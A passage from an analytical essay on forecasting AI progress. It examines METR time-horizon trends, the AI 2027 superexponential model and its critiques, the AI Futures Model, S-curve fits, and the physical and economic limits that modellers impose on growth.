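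Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and found that the horizon rises roughly as training compute to the power 0.454. The table applies this result and the loss formula to a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, then multiplies both by 100 at each step.

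| Training compute | Loss | Distance above the floor | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10,000 times | 1.75 | 0.06 | 65 times |
| 100 million times | 1.71 | 0.02 | 4,300 times |

The last row goes far beyond the evidence, which covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Even within that range, the largest models gain a little less than the power law implies. Some of this shortfall arises because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the third term in the loss formula stayed fixed while the models grew. After correcting for this, Whitfill and colleagues got a better fit, but the curve still bent slightly.

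### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues used the same power law to ask what happens to time horizons if the supply of computing power grows more slowly. They assume that algorithms improve only through experiments, and that the computing power for experiments grows in step with that for training. Using Jones's research equation, they find that in the long run

$$g_Y = \gamma(1+r)\,g_C$$

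where $g_Y$ is the growth rate of the time horizon, $g_C$ is the growth rate of computing power, $r$ is the returns to research and $\gamma$ is the power from the previous section. Slower growth in computing power has two effects here. Training runs grow more slowly, and so does the number of experiments that produce better algorithms. If $g_C$ halves, $g_Y$ halves too.

The equation has no ceiling, but it cannot produce a software intelligence explosion because extra researchers, human or artificial, do not speed up progress without more chips. In a version where human researchers do contribute, Whitfill and colleagues found that halving the growth of computing power slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

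The assumption about experiments makes a large difference if spending stops growing. If only the price of computing power kept falling, $g_C$ would drop to 31 per cent of its present value, and a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double about every 23 months. On Genewein and colleagues' trends, algorithms would keep improving at the same pace, so growth in effective compute would fall only to 62 per cent of its present rate.

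Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues expect AI to reach 50 per cent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if computing power keeps growing at its past rate. They expect 80 per cent reliability to come seven years later than it would if that growth continued.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the growth rate halves three years from now. A milestone that the old trend would reach in two years still arrives on time. One that was four years away arrives a year late, and one that was eight years away arrives five years late.

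The slight bend in the data could make these delays much longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let the benefit of extra training compute shrink as models grow, the slowdown delayed week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. Data from two model families can't settle which version is right. They also estimate from the slope that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

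*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, predicts a milder slowdown. It argues that companies short of computing power would put more money into algorithms, which would partly make up for the shortage. This would work only if researchers can find better algorithms without a matching increase in experiments. The paper also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time until AI can complete month-long tasks.

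Recent data raise a different problem for the forecast. Whitfill and colleagues inferred a constant relationship between computing power and time horizons from the steady growth of both between 2019 and 2025, when the horizon doubled every seven months. Since 2023, it has doubled every 131 days, about 1.6 times as fast, while Genewein and colleagues still describe the growth of the largest training runs as steady. If both findings are right, something besides the supply of chips has been lengthening time horizons. One possible cause is the extra computing power that newer models use while working on a problem, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out of their measure.

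## The AI 2027 time-horizon forecast

Whitfill and colleagues assume that every doubling of the time horizon requires the same proportional increase in computing power. A better-known forecast allowed for each doubling to be easier than the last, in which case the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. That forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over the coding at a leading company in early 2027, and within about a year it is far better than people at all mental work.

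### What the time horizon measures

METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, most of them in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks or estimates how long they would need. AI systems nearly always succeed at tasks that take people less than a minute, and they fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each system's success rates to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time is usually about a fifth as long. Both lengths are in human working time, and the AI system may need far less.

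The 50 per cent horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measured horizon also depends on the skill of the people METR times. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI 2027 team's December 2025 defence of its forecast, suggests that horizons would be about a fifth as long if METR timed top experts.

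### Ten times the first doubling

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is a system that does research coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 copies of it for every human engineer. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was 10 years of human work, at 2,000 hours a year, and Jurkovic's was six weeks.

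Lifland and Jurkovic considered three ways the time horizon might grow. Lifland gave a 45 per cent probability to exponential growth, 45 per cent to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and 10 per cent to growth in which each doubling takes 10 per cent more. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50, 40 and 10 per cent.

In the superexponential branch, the doubling times form a series with a finite sum. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the total for infinitely many doublings is

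$$4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4}{1-0.9} = 40 \text{ months}$$

The total is always ten times the first doubling, and the starting horizon does not appear in it. With the model's 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, turned the rule into a formula in June 2025. With the model's values it is

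$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58}$$

where $H_0$ is the starting horizon and $t$ is in months. This is the simple power law again, with a feedback exponent of 1.15. For dates after the singularity, the formula returns meaningless complex numbers.

The next table shows how the choice of rule affects the dates, in months from the start, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Horizon of six weeks | Horizon of 10 years | Infinite horizon |
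|---|---|---|---|
| 15% shorter | 24 | 28 | 30 |
| 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 5% shorter | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 1% shorter | 43 | 68 | 450 |
| Equal | 45 | 73 | never |
| 10% longer | 71 | 168 | never |

Like the feedback exponent, the rule affects the date when the forecast reaches infinity much more than the dates when it reaches the finite goals. It also determines how much the choice of goal changes the forecast. Lifland's required horizon is 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months to the exponential forecast but only eight months to the forecast with the 10 per cent rule.

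Each simulation in the published model stopped at the required time horizon, so the model never ran to infinity. A separate calculation covered the time from there to superintelligence. For each later milestone, the team guessed how many years people would need without AI's help, then divided by the speed-up from AI. A step that would take people three years would take about seven months at five times the speed. Because the list of milestones is finite, this calculation cannot produce a singularity.

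In every branch of the model, AI also speeds up AI research, which the table leaves out. This speedup makes even the "exponential" branch superexponential in calendar time.

### A curve that ignores its starting point

titotal objected that a forecast of when AI will do long tasks should depend on how long its tasks are now. Under the 10 per cent rule, the horizon could start at a nanosecond, and a superhuman coder could require a horizon of a trillion years, without delaying the forecast past 2029. A Reddit user had tested this by lowering the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

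Growing from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, these doublings take 44 of the 45 months, and the horizon grows from 15 minutes to infinity in the last month.

According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on what AI can already do. Suppose that doubling takes 5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes. On the same curve, the doubling time at a horizon of one millisecond is 40 months, so the horizon would take 33 years from there to reach infinity, instead of four. This answers the objection to the curve itself, but the forecast still depends on two inputs that nobody knows well. Lifland and Jurkovic's range for the first doubling was 2.5 to 9 months, so the horizon would reach infinity in 25 to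 90 months. They gave no range for the 10 per cent.

The data are not enough to estimate the missing range. METR's original series had 11 points, and titotal fitted two superexponential curves to it, each with three adjustable constants. The curves fit almost equally well, but one reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a horizon of a few months by then. The AI 2027 team agreed with this part of titotal's critique.

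More measurements may not soon show which branch is right, because the branches are only starting to separate when horizons become too long for METR's tasks to measure. That limit is a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, which corresponds to an 80 per cent horizon of about three hours. Without any speed-up from AI, the exponential branch reaches it after 16.5 months and the superexponential branch after 14.5. This two-month gap is much smaller than the uncertainty about the first doubling. Claude Mythos Preview apparently reached the limit sooner than either branch implies, which suggests that doublings have taken less than 4.5 months, but not that each one is shorter than the last.

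### Reasons to expect acceleration

One reason Lifland and Jurkovic gave for the superexponential branch was that the horizon had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months since 2019. titotal replied that the speedup could be a temporary boost or the start of a faster exponential, and the team later agreed that it was weak evidence.

Another reason was that companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would mean true progress was slower than the release dates suggest, because companies had held older models longer before release, so the real gaps between those and newer models were longer. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

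The third reason is that longer tasks depend more on general skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and error correction, which help with every kind of long task. Later doublings might therefore need less progress. Under the 10 per cent rule, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes about 60 per cent as much progress as going from one-day to two-day tasks.

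titotal doubted this even for people. An amateur with tutorials might manage a one-week job, but a one-year job needs somebody with years of experience, and AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Neither side has measured the difficulty. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of various doublings before working out what his answers implied for the curve. He concluded that the 10 per cent rule was too aggressive at short horizons, since he expected strong acceleration only once horizons reached weeks or months.

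Only the last argument implies an infinite horizon. An AI system that is better than people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because there is no length at which it starts to fail. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Lifland and Jurkovic had doubts about this argument in April 2025, because success rates might keep falling on longer tasks however good AI became. By December the team relied on it and thought the 45 per cent weight on the superexponential branch had been too low.

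titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, because taken literally it would involve tasks that people could finish only in infinite time. The team replied that the horizon is relative to people. An infinite one requires only that AI succeed often enough at every task people can do, and many harder tasks could remain beyond it.

Lifland supported this with a thought experiment about human coders who work 100 times as fast. In the time an ordinary coder has for a task, they could make 100 independent attempts. If an ordinary attempt succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of theirs succeeds with probability

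$$1-(1-q)^{100}$$

This is above 80 per cent whenever $q$ is above about 1.6 per cent. If $q$ stayed above that level for tasks of every length, the fast coders would have an infinite 80 per cent horizon even though they were no cleverer than anyone else. The calculation assumes that they can recognise a successful attempt, which is hard in long projects with no clear test.

### What becomes infinite

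The thought experiment suggests that the infinity results from how the time horizon is measured. Ord made the same point about the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100 per cent. An 80 per cent horizon can become infinite even if reliability is less than perfect.

Suppose a system can correct most of its mistakes, so that its success rate on longer and longer tasks falls towards a floor $s$ instead of towards zero. For a task that takes people $L$ hours, let the success rate be

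$$s+(1-s)e^{-L/100}$$

| Success rate on the longest tasks ($s$) | 80% horizon | 90% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 79% | 304 hours | 65 hours |
| 79.9% | 530 hours | 69 hours |
| 80% | infinite | 69 hours |
| 81% | infinite | 75 hours |

Between the third row and the fourth, the system gains one success in every thousand very long tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon goes from 530 hours to infinity, but its 90 per cent horizon hardly changes.

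The AI 2027 team expects a similar contrast between the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its best guess is that the index will rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute and eventually level off at a limit on intelligence. The same systems could thus have a finite index score and an infinite time horizon.

If such a system is coming, the horizon has to bend upwards at some point, but the argument doesn't establish when. In the table, the horizon rises steeply only when the floor is already close to 80 per cent. The team accepts that growth could stay nearly exponential until shortly before the end, but considers an earlier, more gradual bend more likely.

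Lifland described one possible early sign in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026 but recorded months earlier. If AI is getting better at long tasks in particular, newer models' success rates should fall less steeply as tasks get longer. He said this did not seem to be happening yet. He also said the method's two biggest limitations are the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape and people's wild disagreement about the horizon needed to automate coding. In the original model, he had set the factor to 0.9 because it seemed "roughly reasonable".

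### From August 2027 to November 2029

Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon model was originally August 2027. Corrections moved it to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 per cent. Lifland made most of the changes in May 2025, following suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The last change fixed an error that titotal found.

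| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Allow for diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later |
| Make superexponential growth less likely at first and more likely at long horizons | 5 months later |
| Add uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later |
| Add uncertainty about how fast doublings shrink | 1 month later |
| Raise the starting estimate of software's share | 1 month earlier |
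| Fix the formula for AI's speed-up of research | 9 months later |

The first five changes together moved the median by 18 months. Their separate effects do not add up to exactly 18 months because each is a rough estimate from 5,000 simulations.

The two largest corrections concern the feedback from AI to research, not the infinite curve. The original model treated a twofold speed-up of researchers as a lasting twofold speed-up of progress, but faster researchers also use up the easy improvements faster. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland gave the example of an AI system that would speed up today's research a million times but would make very little progress if algorithms were already close to their best possible efficiency.

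titotal found the other error by running the model backwards. It implied that in 2022 AI had reduced the speed of research to about 0.6 times what people would have achieved without it. Lifland had meant to interpolate the speed-up that AI adds, starting from zero, but the code interpolated the total speed. Halfway from a speed of 1.1 to one of 8.5, the code gave 3.06 and the intended formula gives 1.87.

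titotal also criticised a widely shared graph that showed the horizon on a superexponential path. The team admitted that the curve did not come from the model. It was supposed to show each doubling taking 15 per cent less time, and a coding error had given it a different shape. Members of the team had compared new AI systems with this curve in public and called the results weak evidence for their forecast. In their defence, they point out that the curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central path, so the new systems would have looked better against the real forecast.

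### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the team replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model forecasts an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff but need not be 30 times as fast. It also models diminishing returns, a slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, and progress after AI has automated research. Its median forecast for a superhuman coder is 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 in the older models.

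The horizon in the new model depends on effective compute instead of time. A parameter $d$ sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. If the first doubling needs effective compute to grow by $\tau$ orders of magnitude, the second needs $d\tau$, the third $d^2\tau$ and so on. With $d$ below 1, the horizon becomes infinite once effective compute has grown by $\tau/(1-d)$ orders of magnitude. Lifland's median for $d$ is 0.92, and he puts about 90 per cent probability on values below 1.

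He chose that range based on his estimates of how difficult the doublings are, giving some weight to how well the curve fits the past. A value of 0.7, for example, fits the past poorly. He conceded on AXRP that somebody with different intuitions could defend a much later date. He called this unavoidable until forecasters agree on a trend to extrapolate.

Setting $d$ to 1 makes the horizon grow exponentially with effective compute. One user who did this in the online version got a forecast of an automated coder in 2042. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median is late 2030, more than a decade earlier. The planned slowdown in computing power partly explains this large gap. For example, the starting horizon might be 15 minutes and the goal 10 years, with effective compute growing tenfold a year and the first doubling taking 4.5 months.

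| | $d = 0.92$ | $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in effective compute needed | 3,000-fold | 1.3 million-fold |
| Time if growth stays tenfold a year | 3.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Time if growth falls to threefold after three years | 4.0 years | 9.5 years |

The slowdown delays the faster path by half a year and the slower one by more than three years, because most of the faster path is over before growth slows. Lifland gives the same reason for the long tail of his forecast. If AI has not automated research by the 2030s, he expects growth in computing power and staff to have slowed a great deal. His 20th percentile for an automated coder was the end of 2027, and his 75th was in the late 2030s or around 2040.

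In the interview, Lifland's median for an automated coder was 2032, including time he added for mistakes in the model and data shortages. The median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, was 2029. Lifland thought he might soon move his date earlier because of strong new models and Anthropic's revenue growth. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April 2026, uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for the time horizon.

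### What limits progress after automation

In the new model, the time horizon no longer matters once AI has automated coding. Progress then depends mainly on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Better coding soon stops helping because the company has a limited number of chips for experiments. Lifland recalled that even infinitely good coding would make software research only about 15 times as fast. Better taste can speed up research further because it gets more out of each experiment.

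Two numbers decide whether this loop accelerates. For each tenfold gain in software efficiency, better taste raises research effort by $M$ orders of magnitude. The next tenfold gain requires accumulated research to grow by $\beta$ orders of magnitude. If we ignore all other limits, software efficiency $E$ follows

$$\frac{dE}{dt} \propto E^{1+M-\beta}$$

This equation has the same form as the one for AI research labour, with $M$ in place of $\lambda$, so it has a singularity if $M$ is greater than $\beta$.

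The AI Futures Project keeps its forecast finite by making abilities level off at "the limits of intelligence". In many simulations, progress slows well before that. With Lifland's inputs, 26 per cent of simulations go from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43 per cent within three years. In some of the rest, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than taste improves, and superintelligence is delayed until more computing power is available.

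The team estimates $\beta$ from the history of AI progress since the 2010s. It has much less evidence for $M$. It asked researchers how much better the best person at an AI company is than the median one, then used the speed at which AI crossed the human range in other fields to estimate how fast it will cross this one. Lifland told AXRP that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly measured how quickly AI's research taste improves as its general abilities grow.

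## How modellers choose limits and justify them

The AI Futures Project keeps its forecast finite by assuming a limit to intelligence, but nobody has measured that limit. Some researchers have looked for a limit in the record of AI progress. Others derive one from physics, engineering, accounting or earlier technologies, or simply pick one.

### How little a distant ceiling shows

A logistic curve's growth rate falls below that of an exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, it grows 1 per cent more slowly, and its midpoint is still 6.6 of its initial doubling times away. If the doubling time were 4.3 months, roughly the recent figure for METR's time horizon, the midpoint would be more than two years away. The slowdown can't be detected any earlier from the curve's height, because the height is below the extended exponential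 by the same percentage.

METR's measurements are far too imprecise to reveal such a gap. *How to game the METR plot* quotes a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is more than four times the central estimate, so if growth were logistic, a single measurement this imprecise could not rule out exponential growth until the horizon had reached about three-quarters of its ceiling.

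Pooling the measurements makes a slowdown easier to detect, but not by enough. A reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.7 to 5.1. At the slow end of that interval, growth is 16 per cent slower than in the central estimate. A logistic curve that had slowed by that much would be only ten months from its midpoint. The slowdown would be even harder to detect in practice, because an observer has to compare growth in two periods, each with fewer models than the pooled data.

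The human times behind the measurements are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no valid human time for 29 per cent of its 228 tasks and uses an expert's figure instead. A statistician who works with METR said in a comment on the reanalysis that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have measured times, and a plateau would show up in the longest tasks. In a note from METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of time horizons.

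The relationship between human time and task difficulty can also change the shape of the time-horizon curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. AI systems passed through the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. Some of the acceleration in those years, and any slowdown just after them, could come from this uneven relationship between time and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall.

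### S-curves fitted to the time horizon

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, whereas METR's own logistic fit had put the midpoint far in the future. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour in February 2025, so the curve's height in June was probably one and a half to two hours, and its ceiling three to four.

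Ge and her co-authors minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR used the horizon's logarithm. Ge's method gives a 16-minute error the same weight whether a model's horizon is 160 minutes, where it is a 10 per cent error, or one minute, where it is a 17-fold error. The few most recent models therefore largely determine the logistic fit. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and her co-authors accept that this comparison is unfair, since METR did not choose its curve to minimise that error. They also had too few models to set some aside for testing the fit.

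Their second model multiplies the S-curves of two technologies, the base language model and the ability to reason step by step. They prove that a product of such curves can look exponential for a long time. Suppose three technologies each raise capability at the same percentage rate. Growth starts at three times that rate, falls to twice and then once as the technologies level off in turn, and then stops unless new technologies keep it going. In their fit, the base model passed its midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

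Later models did much better than these forecasts. In spring 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, at least four times the probable ceiling of the simple curve. Extending METR's original seven-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives about four hours for the same date, so the old exponential was also far too low, as was the two-part model, which had barely diverged from it. METR's chart ends in May, so its data can't be used to check the plateau after July.

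*Position*, the conference version of the paper, claims in its title that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially", but the aim stated in its abstract is only to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. The horizon has recently grown faster than the old exponential, so the title may turn out to be right because growth sped up rather than slowed.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the fit first among forecasts that predicted a plateau too early. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the same of solar installations, but both trends continued. The essay proposes that people who do not understand what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If AI's current era began in 2019, the median forecast is another seven years,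 and the chance that the trend ends within two years is $2/(7+2)$, or 22 per cent.

That default depends on the starting date. The essay says to count from the trend's last change in shape, and METR's horizon has doubled faster since 2023. Counting from then gives the trend three more years, with a 40 per cent chance of a change within two. That change could be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

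The reanalysis of METR's data fitted four growth curves to the same results. All four fitted about equally well, so those results do little to show which curve is right.

| Shape of growth in the time horizon | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law (flexible; fitted as faster than exponential) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
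| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

It also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity. The estimated date of the singularity hardly moved from the author's starting guess, which means the data contained almost no information about it. The record so far therefore cannot locate or rule out either a ceiling or a singularity.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses a stricter method than the S-curve papers. It compares candidate curves by how well each predicts data that was not used to fit it, and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. Such a test can show which curve has predicted better so far, but it can't detect a ceiling that has not yet slowed growth.

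### Where limits come from

Evidence for a limit therefore usually has to come from outside the growth curve. The next table sorts limits by the reasons modellers give for them.

| Ground | Example | What it caps | How far off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | Sunlight that reaches the Earth | Level of energy use | More than 5,000-fold |
| Physical law | Speed of light | Speed of expansion into space | Binds only after the Earth's resources do |
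| Engineering estimate | Best possible AI software | Level of efficiency | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude |
| Engineering estimate | Electric power for the largest training run | Level, which rises as industry builds | End of 2030 on current trends |
| Accounting identity | Spending on chips cannot exceed world output | Level of spending, and then its speed of growth | Under nine years at the 2026 rate |
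| Irreplaceable input | Research tasks that only people can do | Level of research effort | Depends on how many such tasks remain |
| Irreplaceable input | Time to train a new model | Speed | Already about three months per run |
| Past technologies | Software in GATE improves as much again as it has since 2014 | Level of efficiency | 10,000-fold |
| Judgement or convenience | Technology outside AI stays constant in GATE | Speed of economic growth | From the start |

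The table does not rank limits by usefulness. Physical laws and accounting identities are the most certain limits. Most physical limits are too far away to affect a 2030 forecast much, but accounting identities are much closer.

### What physics allows

The best-known physical limit on computing comes from Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

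$$E = k_BT\ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules per bit.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second. Each operation therefore uses about $7\times10^{-13}$ joules, which is 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Later chips are more efficient, but they have closed very little of this gap.

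To turn the gap into a ceiling on efficiency, a modeller has to assume how many bits each operation must erase, which depends on the design of the circuit. Efficiency could rise 250,000-fold if the number is 1,000 bits, or 25,000-fold if it is 10,000. Genewein and colleagues give a growth rate of 1.5-fold a year for computing power per dollar. If energy efficiency grew at the same rate, chips would reach the higher ceiling in about 31 years and the lower one in about 25, a difference of less than six years.

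The minimum energy set by Landauer's law is lower for colder chips, and it does not apply to reversible circuits, which avoid erasing information. No commercial AI chip uses reversible circuits. An engineering estimate for conventional chips, such as the 100,000-fold ceiling in GATE, is less certain than Landauer's law but may be a better guide to the next few decades.

Total energy supply sets another ceiling. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) starts from an energy demand of 633 exajoules a year and calculates how long growth could continue before it reaches various physical limits. It takes the logarithm of the factor by which demand can grow and divides that by the growth rate. At 1 per cent a year, demand would take 3,000 years to match the whole output of the Sun. At 15 per cent, which the paper describes as typical of AI infrastructure, it would take 200 years. After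 roughly 60 years at that rate, demand would match the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

These dates are probably too early for AI, because the paper starts from a figure close to the whole world's energy use and applies a growth rate for AI infrastructure to all of it. AI accounts for only a small part of that use. The calculation still shows how quickly exponential growth uses up even an enormous reserve.

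The speed of light would end exponential growth without setting a ceiling. A civilisation spreading in all directions at a fixed speed can reach a volume that grows as the cube of time, so its resources could keep increasing, but at a falling percentage rate.

These figures don't measure how efficient software can become, which is the limit that matters most for a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden estimated it from comparisons with the human brain. Their median estimate leaves room for 11 orders of magnitude of improvement, more than the gap between the H100 and Landauer's minimum. Their range spans ten orders of magnitude, which makes this limit one of the least certain.

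### Inputs, earlier technologies and convenience

An irreplaceable input can set a ceiling much closer than physics does. Tadepalli derives the research effort that a fixed human staff $L$ could achieve with unlimited computing power, when AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks:

$$\bar R = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is six times the effort of the staff alone when AI can do half the tasks, about 370 times when it can do 90 per cent and about 130,000 times when it can do 99 per cent. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, the ceilings for the same shares are 2.7, 27 and 720 times the effort of the staff alone.

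This ceiling holds only while the share of automated tasks stays the same. If AI learns new tasks, the ceiling rises, and automating the last few per cent of tasks raises it most. A modeller who relies on the ceiling therefore needs evidence that some tasks will resist automation. Chan and colleagues say that no data show which research tasks are likely to do so.

Past technologies are good evidence that growth levels off, but a poor guide to when. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines and stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Each generation reached its limits, but the record kept rising as long as a better engine followed, so a forecaster who had studied only propellers would have expected a plateau much too early. The record finally stopped rising partly because no government or company was willing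 to pay for the next engine.

Modellers have to use judgement where nobody has measured a limit, and they choose some limits at least partly for mathematical convenience, such as Kapitza's sine function and GATE's assumption that technology outside AI stays constant. Such a limit does no harm if it doesn't affect the dates of interest, but it is misleading if readers take the resulting plateau for a finding.

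### How a limit takes hold

Besides the height of a ceiling, a modeller has to choose how growth slows on the way to it. In Burtsev's finite-frontier model, with $x$ again the logarithm of capability and $X$ the limit of the current approach to AI, the pace of research apart from AI's help is proportional to

$$f(x) = \left(1-\frac{x}{X}\right)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, halving the remaining distance halves the pace. With $\beta = 2$, it cuts the pace to a quarter. AI's help pushes the other way, raising the pace by a factor $e^{gx}$ if the strength of the feedback, $g$, is constant. (This $\beta$ plays a similar role to the one in Jones's equation, but here the difficulty becomes infinite at a finite level.)

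Burtsev's reproduction number falls to 1, and the loop stops amplifying, at

$$X-x = \frac{\beta}{g}$$

For a given strength of feedback, acceleration ends at a fixed distance before the limit. Stronger feedback shortens that distance but never removes it. If a breakthrough moves the limit further out, the point where acceleration ends moves out by the same amount.

GATE's logarithmic slowing factor is the case $\beta = 1$. The next table compares it with other slowing factors in the simple power law, using a feedback exponent of 1.2 (so $g = 0.2$) and a ceiling of one million times the starting level.

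| Slowing factor | Level at which the percentage growth rate peaks | Time of the first thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 3.74 |
| Logistic, $1-A/K$ | 167,000 | 3.74 |
| Finite frontier, $\beta = 1$ | 6,700 | 4.80 |
| Finite frontier, $\beta = 2$ | 45 | 6.40 |

The last three rows have the same exponent and ceiling. In the logistic case, growth accelerates until $A$ reaches a sixth of the ceiling. In the last row, growth starts to slow when $A$ reaches 45, less than 1/20,000 of the ceiling, and the first thousandfold gain takes 70 per cent longer.

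Davidson and Houlden assume that returns to research fall by the same amount with each doubling of software. Acceleration then ends after a fixed share of the doublings between the starting point and the limit. That share is $1-1/r$, where $r$ is the starting value of returns to research, so it is one-sixth for their central starting value of 1.2.

Burtsev ran his model with one limit and several feedback strengths. He put "AGI" halfway to the limit and "ASI", or superintelligence, at 80 per cent, and set the pace so that AGI would take 24 years without feedback. In his runs, only part of each improvement feeds back into research at first, and that part grows as AI improves. The second column below follows from his equations.

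| Strength of feedback | Part of the journey in which the loop amplifies | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | none | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 11% to 30% | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | start to 67% | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | start to 87% | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Feedback can still speed up progress after the loop stops amplifying itself. In the middle row, the loop stops amplifying well before AGI, yet AGI arrives in about half the time and ASI in about a quarter. In the second row, the loop never amplifies, but ASI still arrives 22 years earlier.

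The dates are illustrative. Burtsev says no direct evidence constrains the strength of feedback, the value of $\beta$ or how quickly improvements begin to feed back. He took the 24 years from surveys of expert opinion and set the limit to 1 by definition.

### Whether "everything saturates" answers the forecast

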